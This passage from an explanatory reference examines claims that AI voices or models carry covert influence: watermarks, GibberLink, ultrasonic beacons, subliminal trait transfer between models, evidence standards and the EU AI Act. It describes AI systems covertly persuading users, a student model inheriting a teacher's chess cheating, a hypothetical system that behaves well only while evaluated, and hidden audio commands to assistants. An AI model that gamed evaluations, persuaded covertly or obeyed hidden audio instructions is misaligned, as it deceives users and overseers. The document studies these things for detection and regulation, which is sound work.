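Software can read a watermark only if it has the matching detector. San Roman and colleagues trained AudioSeal's detector alongside the generator, so it learnt to find the mark. A speech recogniser receives the same mark as a slight change in the sound and should transcribe the words as usual. The 16 bits are only a number, and interpreting it requires the list of model versions.

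A phone can act on a watermark only if somebody has installed the right detector and programmed the phone to respond to the result. A hidden command needs no such preparation because the device already responds to speech. When a claim about machines signalling to each other through sound involves a receiver that needs special software, an investigator can look for that software on the device. Its absence is good evidence that no message got through.

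### GibberLink and the "secret language"

In February 2025, a video of two AI voice agents spread widely online. One agent phones a hotel to ask about a wedding, and the agent that answers says it is an AI too. They agree to switch to "Gibberlink mode", and the rest of the call is loud chirps. Many posts and headlines presented this as AI systems using a secret language, and some viewers thought the agents had invented it.

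Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built GibberLink at a hackathon in London. They explain on the project's public code page that they gave each agent a tool to use once it had identified the other speaker as an AI and that speaker had agreed to switch. The tool ended the spoken call and started ggwave, an existing open-source program by Georgi Gerganov that sends text as musical tones. The agents' language models kept writing ordinary English. The agents decided only whether the conditions for switching had been met.

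The chirps were not secret either. People could not understand them by ear, as with the sounds of a fax machine, but the screens in the video showed the text of the messages. Starkov and Pidkuiko also invited viewers to decode the sound by playing the video to ggwave's public web page.

The tones were not much faster than talking. The documentation for ggwave gives a rate of 8 to 16 bytes a second, which is at most 16 characters of plain English. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute, with about six characters to a word including the space, gets through

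150 × 6 ÷ 60 = 15 characters a second

Starkov's main argument for the tones was that machines waste computing power when they generate human-sounding speech for each other. This is a reasonable engineering point, though less exciting as news.

Everyone in the room hears GibberLink's signal, so it is not a covert influence channel. It could still make calls harder to supervise if companies adopted something like it, because a manager who listened to a recording would hear only chirps. Companies could address this by saving the text, which both agents already have.

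### Ultrasonic advertising beacons

Advertising companies had already tried sending data to phones in sounds that most people could not hear. In the mid-2010s an Indian company, SilverPush, supplied software that developers could build into their apps. The software used the phone's microphone to detect tones of roughly 18 to 20 kHz in television advertisements. When it detected one, the company could infer that the phone's owner was probably near a television showing that advertisement.

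In March 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission sent letters to 12 developers whose apps appeared to contain SilverPush's software. It warned them that an app could mislead its users if it monitored what they watched without telling them. SilverPush had said that television programmes for American households did not carry its tones.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Threats through Ultrasonic Side Channels on Mobile Devices*, searched for ultrasonic beacons and the software that listens for them. They found SilverPush's software in 234 Android apps and detected beacons in four of the 35 shops they visited in two European cities. They found no beacons in the television streams they recorded from seven countries.

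The 234 apps are good evidence that companies had prepared phones to listen for signals, but they are not evidence that the phones picked any up. The search of television audio suggests that, at least in those countries, they mostly did not. The shop beacons did work, but they served a shopping app that rewarded people for visiting stores, so customers had reason to know it was tracking their visits.

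Beacons are the best precedent for the fear that everyday sound contains messages for phones, because companies used them on the public outside the laboratory. The phone needed a suitable app with permission to use the microphone, and the beacon sent it an identifying code. The resulting data could help an advertiser choose what to show the phone's owner next, but beacons did not take control of the phone or change what the owner wanted to buy. The tones are also too high for a voice file sampled at the usual 24 kHz to carry.

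### Traits that pass from one model to another

"Subliminal learning" can happen when developers train one AI model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). Unlike the subliminal self-help tapes, it involves no listening. Companies often train models this way because a strong model's output is a cheap source of training material for a new one.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues introduced the term in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and Nature published a version of the work in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned (further trained) a student model on the rest. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but after this training it named the owl as its favourite animal more than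 60% of the time, up from about 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite animal did not change in this way.

The same thing happened with other animals and trees, and with computer code in place of numbers. A teacher that gave harmful answers could also pass on that tendency. The effect generally required the teacher and student to start as copies of the same model, which suggests that the numbers do not contain a message about owls that any reader could learn to decode.

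Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that makes the effect less mysterious. Suppose that a teacher and a student start with identical parameters, and that some training shifts the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. Let J describe how the model's outputs on a set of examples respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters move in the direction

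Δ_S ∝ JᵀJΔ_T

and the overlap between the two movements is

Δ_T · Δ_S ∝ |JΔ_T|² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore make the student more like the teacher in other respects. If the two models start with different parameters, J is different for each and the argument fails. The proof covers only a single tiny step, and only a teacher whose parameters have changed. The teacher in the owl experiment received an instruction, which left its parameters unchanged, so the proof does not fully explain that experiment.

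### Attempts to repeat and extend the result

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with models that anyone can download. It worked with Qwen and, more weakly, with Gemma, but hardly at all with Ministral. Some traits also passed on far better than others. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of an ordinary teacher. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that loved them.

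Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more complicated than a harmless preference for one animal. Its team includes some of the original researchers. One teacher answered in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such requests and for none with men's names. Another teacher cheated at a computer chess game. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the same model without the training.

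These students were weaker versions of their teachers. Dubiński and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the set-up, and they describe the experiments as proof that such transfer can happen but do not explain in general when it does. Even so, the chess result is a good reason for developers to care about the behaviour of a teacher model as well as the text it produces.

### The argument that it is an artefact

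In June 2026 Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from one popular method of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them. Apart from a scaling factor, the result is

W = W₀ + BA

where B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. Their width, called the rank, limits how many independent ways the correction can change the model. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at a middling rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles. They passed on less well at lower and higher ranks, and not at all when the researchers fine-tuned every weight.

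The effect also depended on the model's opening instruction. In one test, a student of a teacher model that favoured wolves named wolves in 50% of its answers when this instruction was the same as in training. Without the instruction, it named them in 13%, slightly above the 9% for a model with no such training. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact and an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

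In November, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They noticed that Nief and colleagues had compared all the ranks at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, although low ranks need larger steps. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, the peak at the middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks passed on the trait best.

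They also found that full fine-tuning can pass on a preference if there are enough examples. With 25,800 examples from a teacher that preferred cats, a student trained with the lowest rank of LoRA named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so only 3% of the time. With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of examples was much less effective than adding new ones.

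Feng and colleagues suggest that a student model with plenty of freedom and few examples can memorise them. With more examples or less freedom, it can reproduce the numbers more easily by becoming slightly more like the teacher. This is still a hypothesis, but it accounts for both sets of results.

The effect does occur without LoRA, so the claim in Nief and colleagues' title does not hold. Their finding about the opening instruction still holds, as does the broader point that the effect is unreliable. Feng and colleagues' main figures use whichever learning rate produced the strongest effect, so they show what can happen rather than what an average developer should expect.

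### From numbers to images, and the missing test of speech

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a trait can move between text and other media. The researchers took a model that handles both text and images and trained students from it on numbers in the usual way. They then put each student inside an image generator, where it interpreted the user's written request.

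With a cat student in place, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. An owl student raised the share of owls for "A creature of the night" by 7.9 points. Students of teachers that favoured a colour or an art style barely affected the pictures. The effect on cats also appeared with full fine-tuning, which is further evidence against the LoRA explanation.

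The students seem to have picked up cats as a topic more than an opinion about them. Students whose teacher hated cats also made the generator draw more cats, though the increase was smaller. This makes the result less alarming as a sign that attitudes can spread this way, at least in pictures.

Amjith and colleagues state that nobody had previously studied subliminal learning across different media. Their experiment covered text and images, and no published test shows a model acquiring an unrelated preference from another model's generated speech. Such a test on a cascade might find little beyond what the transcript contains, because the text-to-speech component receives only the words. An end-to-end model would be more interesting to test, since a preference could in principle affect how it produces the sound itself.

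The nearest experiment with speech involves watermarks. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows traits as they fade slowly over several generations of text models, and compares them to "radioactive" watermarks, which survive when someone trains a new model on marked material. In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such a watermark for audio so that voice actors could prove that somebody had cloned their voice without permission. They fine-tuned three audio generators on marked recordings and then detected the mark in the generators' output.

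Generated sound can therefore carry a hidden signal into another model through training. But Li and colleagues designed their signal to survive that training, and the new models reproduced it as a feature of the sound. The models did not acquire a preference or start to behave differently in conversation. Passing on traits like these would be a much bigger step, and the results with text are too uneven to assume that it would happen.

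None of these training experiments is evidence about what a voice does to a listener. A listener's brain is not a copy of the speaking model, and it doesn't adjust to predict the model's next number. Ordinary conversation doesn't retrain a voice assistant either, since its parameters normally stay fixed during a call. The finding closest to listening, made by Zur and colleagues and described by Amjith and colleagues, is that a model can favour owls simply because the number 087 appears in its prompt. That effect needs no training, but it relies on a link between a number and a word inside a particular text model.

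Developers who train models on synthetic material have some ways to protect themselves. Rewording the teacher's text is unreliable, as *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that students often acquired the trait anyway. It also proposes a different training method that reduced the transfer and kept much of what the student was supposed to learn. Amjith and colleagues instead looked for the trait in the student's altered weights. Their method ranked the right word first out of 12,688 for 24 of 30 students, including most of those whose favourite colour never appeared in a picture. It worked less well when the teacher hated something, and the top-ranked word was then usually a negative one such as "disgusting".

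## What evidence a claim should supply

A claim of covert influence combines four separate claims, and people often offer evidence for one as though it proved all four. A watermark, for example, is a hidden signal, but its presence is not enough to establish covert influence.

| | What someone must show | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| **Presence** | The audio contains the signal | Original audio of known origin, compared with clean audio |
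| **Concealment** | Listeners do not notice the signal or its influence | A forced-choice listening test |
| **Effect** | The signal changes what a person or machine does | Random assignment, with participants and staff unaware of who gets the signal |
| **Ordinary use** | The alleged source produces the signal in normal use | Repeated sampling of the unmodified product by independent testers |

The four-part standard is this reference's own proposal. It borrows from published guidance on listening tests and on evaluating attacks, but that guidance was written for other purposes, and someone could follow all of it without establishing covert influence.

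Before any testing, a claim must specify who or what is acting and what effect it is supposed to have. If someone claims only that a voice "affects people", either a rise or a fall in sales would seem to confirm it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) similarly advises researchers who defend machine-learning models against attacks to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

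### Finding the signal

Testers should start with the audio file that the company's servers sent. A clip from social media has often been compressed several times, which can remove a faint signal or add new noise. Testers should also keep an untouched copy of the file and record who captured it, when, and from which version of the product. Nickloff never examined the Judas Priest master tape, which could have confirmed or refuted his theory.

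The clean audio should come from the same voice and pass through the same equipment. Two AI renderings of the same sentence differ anyway, so testers who compare one suspicious clip with one clean clip will almost always find a difference. They need many clips of each kind. They can search half of the clips for a pattern, write down exactly what they found, and check whether it also distinguishes suspicious clips from clean ones in the other half. A pattern that arose by chance will usually fail this check.

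Testing with clean audio is just as important when the receiver is a machine. According to the 2019 guide, researchers should report a model's accuracy when nobody is attacking it. In the experiments on distorted commands, phones failed to recognise a quarter of normally spoken requests for airplane mode. Without that figure, a reader would blame the distortion for every failure.

A real signal may also have an innocent explanation. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a grace period in the EU's AI Act ended on 2 December 2026. Companies whose generative AI was on the EU market before August must now mark its output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. An investigator who finds a faint, regular pattern in an AI voice may have found the label the law requires.

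### Testing whether people notice it

Suppose one person makes 16 choices between two clips in a forced-choice test. The chance of getting at least 12 right by guessing is

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 2¹⁶ = 2,517 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.04

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 right. A score of 12 is therefore fairly good evidence that the person heard something.

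A score below 12 is much weaker evidence that they heard nothing. Someone who hears the difference in 30% of pairs and guesses on the rest will be right 65% of the time on average, but will score 12 or higher in only about 29% of tests.

| Pairs in which the listener hears a difference | Correct choices in the long run | Chance of scoring at least 12 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 4% |
| 30% | 65% | 29% |
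| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 78% | 89% | 98% |

The last row matches the average score that Qin and colleagues reported when listeners compared their sturdier clips with the originals. A short test would easily detect a disturbance like that. A test would need about 70 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the listener who is right 65% of the time.

Testing more people gives a more precise average but creates two new ways to go wrong. If 20 people who hear nothing each make 16 choices, the chance that at least one of them scores 12 or more is

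1 − 0.962²⁰ ≈ 0.54

so a report that "one listener could hear it" may mean very little. Conversely, if one of the 20 hears the difference every time and the others guess, the group's expected average is only 52.5%. Researchers who publish just the average would probably conclude that nobody could hear the signal. They should publish each person's score and retest anyone who does unusually well.

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications technology, has published stricter guidance for broadcasters. Its *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015) covers defects so slight that people can detect them only under carefully controlled conditions. The listener hears the original and then two unlabelled clips, one of which is the original again. Neither the listener nor the staff know which is which. The listener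 grades both clips on a scale from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible") and can switch between them at will, because people quickly forget fine details of sound.

The ITU recommends trained experts and says 20 are often enough. It also advises against more than 10 to 15 comparisons in one session, because tired listeners make mistakes. At that rate, one person would need at least five sessions, with long breaks between them, to make the 70 choices.

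ITU's most useful rule is that before researchers accept that listeners hear no difference, they must show that the test was sensitive enough to reveal one. They can include some clips with defects known to be audible to experts but not to novices. If the listeners miss those too, the researchers have to find new listeners and run the test again. A claim that a signal is imperceptible should meet this requirement, because poor headphones and a noisy room could otherwise make almost any signal seem inaudible.

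*On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that proof of imperceptibility needs a soundproof room and controlled headphones, because researchers cannot check the hearing or equipment of people they recruit online. The paper used online listeners only to test whether its altered audio sounded plausible. Researchers could also easily miss a very faint disturbance if they tested for it with ITU's separate method for audio of intermediate quality (ITU, 2015).

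The ITU's experts train on the recordings beforehand and know what to listen for, so they may hear a signal that an ordinary user would miss. Researchers who call a signal "imperceptible" should test it on trained listeners who can compare the recording with the original. If they claim only that people won't notice the signal, they should play the recording once to people who don't know there is anything to find.

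When a person is the intended receiver, a score at chance also counts against the claimed effect. In Cheesman and Merikle's colour-naming experiment, the hidden word had almost no influence once people could no longer pick it out from four options. The most promising evidence for subliminal influence would be listeners who say they hear nothing but still choose correctly more often than chance. For hidden commands, a chance score from human listeners doesn't count against the claimed effect, because the intended receiver is a machine.

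A forced-choice test doesn't help with influence through tone of voice, because everyone can hear the tone. Researchers can instead ask all participants whether the assistant seemed to be trying to persuade them, then compare the answers of those who got the persuasive version with the answers of those who didn't. When Velez and colleagues did this, people whose chatbot had secretly argued about basic income gave answers 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than the comparison group. They were also slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot, though they trusted it about as much. Some of them had apparently sensed something, though few could have said what.

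### Measuring a change in behaviour

An experiment on an AI voice needs random assignment and, like the label-swapping experiments on self-help tapes, should be double-blind. The number of people it needs depends mainly on the size of the effect it is meant to detect.

Suppose that people rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 and that the standard deviation of their answers is 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of d points, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

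n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² ÷ d² ≈ 9,800 ÷ d²

people. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. A 1-point shift therefore needs about 9,800 people per group. A 21-point shift is 21 times as large but needs only 1/441 as many, or about 23.

Small experiments can also exaggerate effects. With 23 people per group, a difference has to exceed about 14 points to be statistically significant. If a voice moves people by 1 point, any significant result in the right direction from such an experiment will be at least about 14 times the true effect. Researchers are more likely to publish significant results, so published estimates of the effects of subtle signals will tend to be too large.

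The shifts of 1 and 21 points match the results that Velez and colleagues got by treating one survey question as a ballot proposal. They decided on that analysis after the experiment. Its standard error for the covert arguments was 1.36 percentage points, so even with 2,566 people it had little chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point. With the same precision per person, an 80% chance would take

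2,566 × (2.8 × 1.36 ÷ 1)² ≈ 37,000 people

The main measure combined three questions and was more sensitive. It did reach significance, but only just (p = .025, one-sided). Together, the two results are much stronger evidence against a large effect than for a small one.

If a signal influences people, a larger dose should usually have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues estimated in advance how often each person's conversations would give the chatbot an opening. The third of people with the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their attitudes did not change more. This slightly weakens the case for a covert effect, but fewer than two conversations in eight weeks is a very small dose. A comparison between, say, 2 and 20 conversations would be more informative.

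### Testing the product people use

To show that a company's product sends the signal, independent testers have to use the product as customers do, on ordinary accounts and many times. An audit announced in advance may not be enough. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of an AI system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, stops its undesirable behaviour, and resumes it afterwards.

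The testers' choice of topics matters as well. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations with the people it was supposed to influence. A sample of 100 such conversations would have about a 97% chance of including at least one. But the researchers also cite data from Anthropic showing that elections or voting came up in only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. A random sample of 100 of those would contain no election conversation at all about 60% of the time:

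(1 − 0.0051)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.60

Testers who suspect political influence should therefore raise the subject themselves as well as sampling everyday use. They could also compare the answers given to accounts with opposite opinions. The chatbot in the experiment argued for basic income to its opponents and against it to its supporters, so comparing two such accounts could have exposed the influence even if each conversation looked harmless on its own.

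Velez and colleagues argue that such audits should work because covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says. They cite a case from May 2025, when the chatbot Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Anyone could read those replies, but an auditor looking for influence through tone or a masked signal would have to analyse the sound as well as the transcript.

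*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tells researchers to test a defence against the strongest attacks they can devise, assuming the attacker knows how the defence works. This is sensible for engineers, because real attackers will look for the weakest point, but it does not test ordinary use.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, contrasts the large effects of AI persuasion in experiments with what he sees as a complete lack of evidence for it in everyday life. His observation counts against huge effects on a mass scale, since a 21-point shift among millions of voters would be hard to miss, but it can't rule out small ones. If a 1-point shift takes 37,000 people to detect in a controlled experiment, nobody will spot it in an election campaign, where voters hear from many sources and no one assigns them at random.

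### What the EU ban requires

The EU's ban on harmful subliminal and manipulative techniques, in Article 5 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its guidelines two days later. They list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
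- The techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour substantially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Some of these conditions go beyond what a scientist would need, and others fall short of it.

| | Evidence for a scientific claim | Evidence for the EU ban |
|---|---|---|
| **Concealment** | Listeners fail to notice the signal or its influence | Unnecessary if the technique is manipulative or deceptive |
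| **Effect** | A measured change in behaviour | A plausible link to a likely change |
| **Ordinary use** | The unmodified product produces the signal | Any use of the system can count |
| **Harm** | Unnecessary | Significant harm, actual or likely |

The requirement of significant harm excludes many uses of subliminal techniques. The European Commission would allow a chatbot that used them to help people stop smoking, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm. It would also allow a language course that used them openly, with the learner's consent. By the same reasoning, an AI version of *Building Self-Confidence* would probably be legal even if it worked.

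On the other hand, an authority does not have to wait for an experiment or for the effect to happen. The Commission borrows the idea of an "average" person from consumer law, where the test "is not a statistical test". An authority can therefore judge how a typical person would react without proving that a certain percentage of people changed their behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum adds that the ban can apply even when people know about a technique but cannot resist it.

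Science can still affect the outcome, because the Commission expects authorities to consider "existing scientific knowledge and methods". An authority that brought a case over masked speech would have to explain why the message should work when laboratory effects of masked words fade within half a second. The Commission also says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. A case about deception with a cloned voice, another of the Commission's examples, would be much easier to make.

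Besides quiet or masked messages, the European Commission's guidelines list "subaudible cueing" as a subliminal technique. This includes sounds too quiet for the human ear to perceive at all, and might include ultrasound, although the example mentions only volume. But the guidelines also say that a subliminal technique must be capable of influencing behaviour. A sound that a person's senses don't register in any way can't do this, so the example may describe something the ban could never cover.

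National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the supervision highly fragmented and decentralised. It is unclear whether any authority has yet applied the ban to subliminal audio, and a national case might attract little attention elsewhere.

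EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began a wider phase of enforcement on 2 August 2026. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. These powers are separate from national enforcement of Article 5, but they could help evaluate a claim about a voice model, because the Commission may be able to examine a system that outside researchers can reach only through an app.

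Article 5 has since gained another prohibition. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual content without the consent of the person shown. The wording that Jarovsky quotes includes audio, but it concerns what a recording depicts, not hidden influence.

Older laws may be more useful against hidden advertising. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the EU's directive on audiovisual media prohibits subliminal techniques in commercial communications. EU consumer law also bans misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm.

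### Three invented claims

Suppose someone claims that a shopping assistant's voice contains inaudible suggestions to buy the more expensive version of a product. If the audio is sampled at 24 kHz, it can't carry frequencies above 12 kHz, so the suggestions can't be ultrasonic and testers would look for quiet or masked speech. They could compare this audio with the assistant's answers about products that come in only one version, which should contain no such suggestions. If they found a masked voice, they would still need to show that listeners could detect it better than chance without noticing any words.

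The effect would be the hardest part of the claim to establish. If 10% of customers normally choose the expensive product, an experiment would need about 14,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%. A large retailer could easily run that experiment on its own customers, but outsiders could not. Internal records of such a trial would therefore be the most valuable evidence, and a regulator or court could obtain them more easily than a researcher could.

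The EU guidelines give a very similar example, in which a chatbot embeds inaudible signals in advertisements to push people into harmful financial decisions. Persuading someone to spend an extra €5 on headphones would probably not be harmful enough to violate the AI Act, though it might well break the rules on advertising or unfair sales practices.

A claim that an AI-made podcast gives commands to a nearby smart speaker would be much easier to test. Testers could download the episode from an ordinary podcast app and play it to the speaker 20 times, mixed at random with 20 plays of a clean version. Someone who did not know which version was playing would read the speaker's history and record what it did. If the speaker carried out the command in 10 plays of the suspicious version and none of the clean one, a split that lopsided would have about a 1 in 4,600 probability of happening by chance.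 Those 40 plays would establish an effect on that speaker, whereas detecting a 1-point effect on people can take nearly 20,000 participants.

Testers could check whether the command was hidden by playing the episode once to people who had not been warned about it. They would also have to find out where the command came from. They could make new episodes with the same AI software, and if none of these affected the speaker, they should suspect that somebody had added the command afterwards. Even a proven attack would fit poorly under the EU ban, which concerns distortion of people's decisions. If a speaker unlocks a door while the speaker's owner is asleep, the owner has not made a decision, so laws against computer misuse would be more relevant.

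The third invented claim is that an assistant uses a warmer tone when it describes products from companies that pay its maker. Everyone can hear the tone, so its presence is easy to check. Testers could collect several hundred descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored products and ask people to rate the voice without knowing which is which. To rule out the words as the cause, some raters should hear the recordings after software has made the words unintelligible but kept the pitch and rhythm. If the sponsored descriptions still sounded warmer, the testers would also have good evidence about ordinary use.

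An experiment could then give people the same product description in either the warmer or the ordinary tone and offer them a chance to actually buy the product. Earlier experiments make some effect plausible, at least for people who have little other information. To check whether the influence was hidden, researchers would ask both groups how hard the voice seemed to be trying to sell them something. If the warmer voice sold more but seemed no pushier, the influence would have gone largely unnoticed. If people recognised the sales pitch and bought the product anyway, the persuasion would have been open.

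### Warning people before the proof is complete

A reasonable objection to this standard is that it could delay warnings, and people could come to harm in the meantime. A listening test takes weeks, a large experiment can take months, and the company may be the only one with the data needed to settle the question. A company could also exploit the standard by refusing access to its product and then pointing out that nobody had proved the claim.

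The objection is right about action but not about belief. Whether to believe a claim depends on how likely it is to be true. Whether to take a precaution also depends on how bad the harm would be and what the precaution costs. In the simplest case, a precaution that would prevent the harm is worth taking if

p × H > C

where p is the probability of the harm, H is its size and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2% chance that hidden audio will make its assistant leak customers' email, and that a leak would cost €5 million. It should be willing to spend up to €100,000 on preventing the leak, even though it is 98% confident that no leak will happen.

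Security engineers already work this way. Google fixed the Gemini read-aloud flaw without waiting for a criminal to exploit it. SafeBreach did not need to show that ordinary messages contained hidden instructions, because the flaw was real and an attack could have done serious damage.

Public warnings can prompt mistaken complaints. After the "Phone Now" broadcast, viewers who had heard about Vicary's cinema reported urges to eat and drink. A warning that AI voices contain hidden sales messages could likewise lead people to notice ordinary impulses and blame the voice. Their complaints would then seem to confirm the warning. Precautions built into the product, such as limiting what an assistant can do, do not have this side effect.

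If a company refuses access, the claim remains unproven but may still be true. The refusal gives a regulator some reason to demand the recordings or run its own tests on the model, particularly if outsiders have already found a signal. But companies also refuse access to protect trade secrets and users' privacy, so a refusal is not evidence of a hidden message.

An early warning can be accurate if it specifies which parts of the claim have evidence. After the AudioHijack experiments, for example, a newspaper could have reported that researchers had made several AI models follow instructions hidden in audio files, but had not tested smart speakers or asked people whether they could hear the changes. That would have given developers enough information to start restricting their assistants' tools, without giving smart speaker owners a reason to unplug their devices.
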